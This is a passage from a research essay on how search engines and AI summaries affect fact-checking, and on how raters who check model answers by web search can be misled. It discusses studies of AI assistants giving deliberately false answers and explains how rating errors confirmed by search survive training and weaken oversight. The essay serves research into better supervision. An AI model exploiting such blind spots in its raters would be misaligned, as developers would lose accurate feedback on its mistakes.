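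Google objected that many of the "so-called 'failed' responses" gave useful context and links, and that the queries were rare. The first objection is partly fair, because a page of ordinary results needed only one useful link to pass, while NPR judged a summary by its text. But people click less when they see an AI Overview, so many would never reach those links. The rarity of the queries does make the test a poor guide to everyday searches, and 15 pieces of state propaganda are also a poor sample of the mistakes chatbots make by themselves.

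Full Fact (2026) published a less favourable test of chatbots two days before NPR published its results. Several models gave Full Fact misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels, both before and after its fact-checkers had written about the claims. A published correction didn't always lead to a correct answer. Someone would have to put the same questions to a search engine to show whether its links would have done better.

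Full Fact got a milder result when it asked leading chatbots 22 questions, mostly about settled facts and civic matters such as voter ID, every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. The common faults were giving out-of-date figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Chatbots probably do better on these questions than on new rumours because official sources have already answered them.

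### When the right answer is "no"

A person checking a chatbot's mistake often asks a question whose true answer is "no", such as whether the Romans used sundials at night. Liu, Feng and colleagues found that search engines, language models and AI summaries all do worse on such questions (*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, 2026).

Researchers put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs to three search engines, three language models without web access and three AI summaries. For the search engines, they simulated a "lazy" user who accepts the first result with a clear answer and a "diligent" one who takes the majority answer of the first three. The table shows accuracy when a system gave a clear answer.

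| System | True answer "yes" | True answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, lazy user | Above 88% | 32% to 45% |
| Search engines, diligent user | Above 91% | Almost the same |
| AI summaries | Above 82% | Below 60% |
| Language models | Above 77% | Below 65% |

This weakness is hard to see in the overall accuracy figures. All nine systems were right on 73% to 79% of the questions they answered clearly, but the true answer was "yes" for 69% of all the questions, so someone who always said yes would have done nearly as well.

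Even in the best case for the lazy user, the first result with a clear answer gave a wrong "yes" to 55% of the questions whose answer was "no". If it gave a "yes" to 88% of those whose answer was "yes", its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 (0.88 ÷ 0.55), which would raise confidence in an answer from 90% to about 93.5%. Reading three results instead of one hardly helped with false claims, as expected if the results share errors.

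Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages support claims more often than they explicitly deny them, and that language models tend to accept a question's premise. AI may lessen the problem somewhat, since the language models and some of the summaries did better than the search engines on questions whose correct answer was "no". But AI also left more questions unanswered. Alibaba's Qwen-Max model gave no clear answer to 57% of questions, while the lazy user got no clear answer from Baidu's search engine for 4.5%.

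No real users took part. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that was also one of the systems tested, derived the correct answers from passages in an older collection. People who checked samples mostly agreed with the automatic labels, but less often for search results than for summaries. The size of the gap between links and AI is therefore less certain than the size of the gap between "yes" and "no".

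### People who get help from an AI

An answer can help or mislead people only if they believe it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 67 people in the US and UK. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

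Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, while those who started with the right one kept it in 99%. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot misjudged, so these figures measure the benefit of an AI that is nearly always right.

In the unaided test at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the fall was on fake items. Participants took both tests just after using the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the fall as a decline from before the study. On the items they judged at the start of a session, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance.

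A month with the chatbot may not have damaged anyone's judgment. Every participant used it, so there was no comparison group to show how much people would have declined anyway through tiredness or boredom. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause. The results suggest that people learned little they could apply without the chatbot, though MIT News reported that about a quarter felt they were improving.

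*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 917 people answered questions about videos, some under a minute long and others one to five minutes. One question was about the age of the man who arrived with a lift truck in the 2025 Louvre robbery. A control group had only the videos, and a second group also had a helpful AI assistant. In a third group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the last.

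Among people who hadn't watched the part of the video with the answer, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for short videos and 35 for long ones. The deceiving assistant lowered it by 29 points for short videos and 32.5 for long ones, to around 20%. It lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points among people who had watched that part. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every group, so misled people felt about as sure as everyone else.

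In the last round with short videos, 7.9% of participants with the helpful assistant asked it and then checked its answer by watching the relevant part, compared with 15.7% of those with the deceiving assistant. But many more accepted its answer without watching.

### How often the AI has to be right

The video experiment's gains and losses give a rough idea of how accurate an AI must be to help more than it harms. Let G be the gain in accuracy when the AI is right, L the loss when it is wrong, and p the share of questions it gets right. Then

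net effect = p × G − (1 − p) × L

The effect is positive when p is greater than L ÷ (G + L). For people who hadn't watched the relevant part of a long video, that threshold is 32.5 ÷ (35 + 32.5), or 48%.

| Participants | Gain from helpful AI | Loss from deceiving AI | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos, hadn't watched | 27 points | 29.1 points | 52% |
| Long videos, hadn't watched | 35 points | 32.5 points | 48% |
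| Short videos, had watched | 3 points | 9.4 points | 76% |
| Long videos, had watched | 7 points | 5.1 points | 42% |
| Short videos, everyone | About 7 points | About 28 points | 80% |
| Long videos, everyone | About 12 points | About 35 points | 74% |

The last two rows are estimates that weight the accuracy of people who had and hadn't watched the relevant part by how common each was in each group. The break-even point is much higher in these rows because the assistant changed what people did. With long videos, the control group watched the relevant part for about 72% of questions, but people with a helpful assistant did so for only 38%. Many relied on the AI instead of a good source, so they lost more accuracy when it was wrong.

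These two rows are also more reliable. The researchers randomly chose who got an AI assistant, but participants decided whether to watch the video, so those who skipped it with an assistant may differ from those who skipped it without one.

The calculation treats the helpful assistant as always right and the deceiving one as always wrong. In fact, the helpful one was right 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the round and the length of the videos, and the deceiving one was right 8% to 10% of the time. Correcting for this lowers the last two break-even points to about 78% and 70%.

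It also assumes that people would react to occasional mistakes as they did to a round of deliberate ones. The loss from ordinary mistakes could be smaller, because the researchers told the deceiving assistant to be confident and specific, and it had already earned people's trust. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 304 people that detailed answers with moderate confidence changed beliefs the most. A further assumption is that the AI's mistakes are no more common on questions people would also get wrong without it. If they are more common on those questions, people lose less by trusting it.

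The break-even point depends just as much on what people would use instead of the AI. Participants could always find the right answer by watching a video, but a web searcher may find only bad pages, as in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues. The break-even point would then be lower, because the alternative to the AI would be less reliable.

With those reservations, AI search probably helps on many factual questions but may not on disputed news. Oumi's 91% accuracy figure for AI Overviews is well above 80%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time, which puts their accuracy below 72%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study of four chatbots that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections,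 though an error may not concern the point a reader wants to check.

Average accuracy can still mislead someone who uses one AI to check another. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, and an AI summary is right on 95% of the questions the chatbot gets right but only 55% of those it gets wrong. The summary's overall accuracy is 91%, well above the break-even point. But its 55% accuracy on the chatbot's mistakes, which the check is supposed to catch, is well below 74% to 80%. A person using the summary could therefore give more right answers overall and still miss mistakes they would have caught by reading a good source carefully.

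### The missing experiment

Aral and colleagues describe two randomised experiments in which people using AI search finished in half the time of those using ordinary search, made fewer queries and were about as accurate when the model was right. Møller and colleagues describe what appears to be the same work and add that people relied too much on the model when it was wrong. They also cite studies in the US and UK in which people learned roughly as much about politics from chatbots as from Google.

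None of these experiments shows whether people checked facts better before AI pages and summaries became common. That would take a randomised trial in which three groups of laypeople check the same chatbot answers, some right and some wrong. One group would use AI search on today's web, the second would get only links from today's web, and the third would get only links from an index of pages published before 2023. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the AI answer, and comparing the last two would show the effect of pages published since then, whether written by people or AI.

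The researchers would have to use the same ranking software for both sets of links. They would also have to choose questions whose answers haven't changed since 2022, or the old index would look worse because it lacked recent facts. They would need to report how often each group accepted wrong answers separately from how often it accepted right ones, because searching increased both in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues.

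Parts of such a trial have already proved practical. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment in which the Washington Post randomly showed some readers an AI answer above its search results and others only the results. Both versions drew on the same articles, and the analysis covered 37,561 readers. But it examined which news people paid attention to, not whether they could tell true claims from false ones.

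How well a model checks facts can depend heavily on the evidence it has. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center reports that the best-performing model setup scored 0.90 out of 1 on political fact-checking when researchers gave it summaries of existing fact-checks, up from 0.27 without them. A trial that varied only the format, showing people either AI answers or links, could therefore credit or blame the AI for the quality of the pages it drew on. That is a good reason to vary the search index too.

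The trial wouldn't have to be huge. If one group accepted 50% of the chatbot's wrong answers and another 45%, about 1,600 judgments of wrong answers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The trial would need somewhat more if each person judged several answers. The first experiment by Aslett and colleagues had about 1,100 judgments of false articles in each group. The old index would be harder to get. Researchers could build one from Common Crawl's snapshots, but only a search company could rank those pages the way its own engine does.

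## What this means for people who judge model answers with search

Language model developers can't wait for such a trial, because they already rely on people who check AI answers by searching the web. These people, often non-experts, rate answers for training, provide the human scores that developers compare with a model's, and take part in tests of how well people can supervise AI.

### Non-experts with a browser

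In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how well people do this kind of rating. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. They asked people recruited online to research each sentence on the web and judge whether it was accurate. Individual raters matched the verdict of a more reliable group of raters 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several raters matched it 80.6%.

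People's scores on a test, called a human baseline, show how hard the test is. GPQA, a 2023 test, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than half an hour per question on average and scored 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing would have given 25%. Specialists in each field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for questions they later recognised as flawed.

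The non-experts searched before Google launched AI Overviews, so their 34% score mainly reflects what people could find through links. If the test were repeated today with unrestricted web access, non-experts could copy answers from AI summaries, and the human baseline would partly be a model's score. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top model score of 95.45% on the test's hardest 198 questions, so a non-expert who copied a good summary might beat the specialists.

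*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether non-experts can supervise a model that is more capable than they are. The study showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two options, and the model chose the right one 75% of the time. The freelancers knew that it was usually but not always right. They researched each question for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and recorded their screens. Their final answers were right 73% to 74% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

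The research also made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for those. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who had already seen an answer counted any page that supported part of it as confirmation. Banning AI tools during the search didn't prevent this. A simple remedy would be to have raters search and write down their own answer before they see the model's. Ten people who searched and answered without ever seeing the model's answers also averaged 73%. Two of the ten outscored all 106 freelancers, and two scored lower than nearly all the freelancers. With scores this varied, ten people are too few to show whether the remedy helps.

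### What wrong approvals do to training

Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong and a rater approves any answer that search confirms. In the earlier Bayes calculation, an independent page repeated 5% of the chatbot's mistakes, and a page with a 50% chance of being a copy repeated 52.5%. The share of all answers that the rater wrongly approves is then

independent page: 10% × 5% = 0.5%

possible copy: 10% × 52.5% = 5.25%

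Wrong approvals become about ten times as common, although the model is no worse and the rater is no less careful.

Training favours the kinds of answer that raters approve, so it tends to remove the mistakes that search exposes and keep those that search confirms. Suppose the model gives 2,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. Web pages have copied 100 of these mistakes, so the raters approve all 100. Of the other 100 mistakes, they approve five and reject 95. Training then removes 80 of the rejected mistakes and none of the approved ones.

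| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 (10%) | 120 (6%) |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 105 | 105 |
| Wrong answers that raters reject | 95 | 15 |
| Share of mistakes that search exposes | 47.5% | 12.5% |

The model has improved, but by less than its developer would think. Raters notice 84% fewer mistakes, while the true number has fallen by 40%. In another round of rating by search, raters would also approve most of the remaining mistakes.

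The effect would be worse if search also led raters to reject right answers, because the developer would then train the model towards the mistake.

All this is an inference from how training works. No published study seems to have measured the effect for raters who use search, but Jain and colleagues warn more generally that unreliable feedback can reward answers that only look good. The size of the effect depends on how often search repeats a model's mistakes, which is also unknown.

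Developers often have several people rate the same answer, but agreement among them wouldn't reveal this problem. If three raters each miss 20% of mistakes independently, their majority vote misses only 10.4%. If all three read the same false overview, they all approve the mistake, and their agreement makes the label look more reliable.

A checker can also agree with human judges often and still miss most of the bad items, if bad items are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested AI models as checkers of a grammar benchmark. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94% to 95% of items but found only 9% to 20% of the bad ones, while a single human judge found 47%. Since only 5.5% of the items were bad, a checker that approved everything would have agreed with the majority about as often as the models did.

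### Documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They had a model extract facts, such as where a study took place, from three articles about threatened animals, and replaced about 30% of its answers with plausible false ones. They asked 162 people to mark each answer correct or incorrect. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw a model's explanation of why the answer was right.

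| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False answers caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |
| True answers accepted | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them, given that 30% of the answers were false. Passages cut the time people took by more than a quarter. Overall accuracy didn't differ clearly between the three groups, but people with explanations missed most of the false answers. They also had more trust in the AI that wrote the answers, and were just as confident in their own judgments as the other groups.

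Explanations did the most harm on answers that summarised or listed several points. For these answers, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than people with explanations. Passages may also leave out something a rater needs to judge such answers, though the difference in accuracy between passages and the full article could be due to chance.

The test put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. Participants read that "a different AI" would check the answers, but the same model wrote both the answers and the checks. The study also gave people the right document from the start. A rater who searches the web has to find one first, and a passage from a false page would support a false answer.

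### Hiding AI summaries from raters

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for hiding AI summaries. The researchers asked 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain, and randomly varied the search page they saw. Of those who saw links alone, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who saw an AI overview designed to give the wrong answer. Average confidence was 5.3 out of 7 in both groups. A third group saw the same kind of false overview but could also chat with an AI coach about checking sources, and 52.2% of them answered correctly.

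Hiding AI summaries can take almost no effort. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had its comparison group search in Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI overview. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used firewalls to block both AI summaries and chatbots. Firewalls are harder to get around, but they require the organisers to supply the laptops and phones.

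Written rules on AI summaries seem to be rare. In *GISA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 15 graduate students research answers for a test of search software and told them to ignore Google's AI summaries. A browser extension recorded the students' queries, results pages and clicks, but those records can't show whether a student read a summary at the top of the page.

Google's guidelines for its raters mention AI Overviews. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* describes a minor revision in September 2025 that left the overall guidance unchanged. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, points out in *google quality raters now rate ai overviews* (2025) that in all three new examples, raters assess an overview. Neither account mentions a rule about using an overview to check a fact, which is a different task from grading one.

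Raters who search with the AI summary turned off still see AI-written pages among the links. They also no longer search the way most people do. The study in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) disabled overviews for students despite this drawback. This difference matters for a baseline meant to represent ordinary searchers, but not for a training label, which only has to be correct.

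### Recording sources and requiring primary ones

A developer that records which pages each rater used can see when three approvals relied on the same page and count them as one. *ABC-Bench* (2026) asked the people who set its human baseline to list their sources and say whether they had used AI, and had those hired through the freelance site Upwork turn on screen capture. Listing sources takes raters about a minute, while recordings take staff time to review and raise privacy concerns. No study here tested whether keeping records makes ratings more accurate, and a list of pages doesn't show where those pages got their claims.

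Records would also make published baselines easier to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, asks developers to state how much time people had and what resources they could use, such as the internet. Since "internet access" may now include an AI-written answer, developers should also state whether people could see AI summaries.

Requiring a primary source deals with the problem more directly, because the rater has to trace the claim to its origin. For *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of AI on Canadian law, annotators could use only court cases or regulations as evidence. They had to choose their documents before an AI helped draft the answer, and the software then locked their choices. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test covering 285 graduate subjects, required credible sources with screenshots after finding that even some expert annotators had confirmed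 their answers on unreliable exercise websites.

These projects show that the rule is practical, but they didn't measure how many mistakes it prevented. It works best in fields such as law, where official texts settle many questions. Elsewhere, a non-expert may spend half an hour finding a scientific paper and then misread it. Developers would also need to let raters answer "can't tell", or the rule would push them to cite a document that only seems relevant.

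### A fixed collection or another company's model

A developer could have raters search a fixed, dated collection of documents instead of the live web. Raters would all work from the same evidence, and the developer could repeat a check years later. Like a pre-2023 archive, the collection would exclude copies of the model's mistakes published after its date, but it would still contain older errors.

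Such a collection would also need regular updates. Zhu and colleagues judged that the answers to 150 of their 373 questions (40%) could change within three years, and they planned to update those answers every month.

Using a different company's model to help raters is easier, but the benefit is probably modest, since pairing models from different families made little difference in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. Irons and colleagues used the same model for answers and explanations, so their study can't show whether another model's explanations would have misled people less.

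### Planting known errors

Developers can mix answers they know to be wrong into raters' normal work and count how many the raters catch. If raters catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%. With 400 planted errors and the same result, the range would narrow to between 76% and 84%. Checking those 400 answers would cost $7,000 at the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid for long research, or about $60 at the pay and speed in the study by Irons and colleagues, where people had the article in front of them.

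In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers with graduate-level training in machine learning compared research plans with versions that contained a planted flaw. They preferred the original in only 59% of 210 cases. Some of the changes may not have made the plan clearly worse, so experts need to check planted errors first.

The choice of test errors matters even more when raters use search. A newly invented falsehood appears on no web page, so search will rarely confirm it and the measured catch rate will be too high. A better test would reuse real chatbot mistakes that specialists have corrected, including some that web pages repeat, such as the claim that elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. The developer could show AI summaries to some raters and hide them from others, then compare how many of these mistakes each group caught. Of all these changes, only this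 test would let a developer see whether the others are working.

### The case against banning AI tools

The accuracy lost by banning AI tools could outweigh the independence gained. Jain and colleagues' AI rater, which searches the web, was right on 87.7% of the Gemini sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of people working alone. But the labels that counted as correct came from human raters, so if those raters and the AI relied on the same false pages, some shared mistakes would count as right answers.

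People still did better than the AI rater on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, judging 71.3% correctly compared with its 60.5%. When people judged those sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people also saw the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its verdict.

Hiding the AI's verdict from raters mattered. On the same 280 sentences, the quotations alone raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not detectably lower it where the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. This fits Irons and colleagues' finding that showing people passages is safer than showing them explanations.

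The case for AI help is stronger if a developer wants accurate labels overall than if it wants to catch mistakes. Suppose raters check 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and perform as raters did in the study by Irons and colleagues. With the full article, they would approve 26 wrong answers and reject 82 right ones, for a total of 108 bad labels. With explanations, they would approve about 60 wrong answers, more than twice as many, but reject only 17 right ones, for a total of 77 bad labels.

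A similar tradeoff applies to AI Overviews. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, false overviews lowered accuracy by 22.7 points. If overviews are right 91% of the time, a correct one would need to raise accuracy by only 2.2 points to offset this. On the questions the model gets wrong, where overviews may be right only 55% of the time, the gain would need to be about 19 points. Bink and colleagues didn't test correct overviews, so the real gain is unknown.

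The right amount of help can also change as raters gain experience. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters scored 82.7% without help, up from 75.1%. Showing them the AI's evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the hard sentences, and showing its reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A developer that allows AI help would therefore have to keep planting errors to find out when the help stops being useful.
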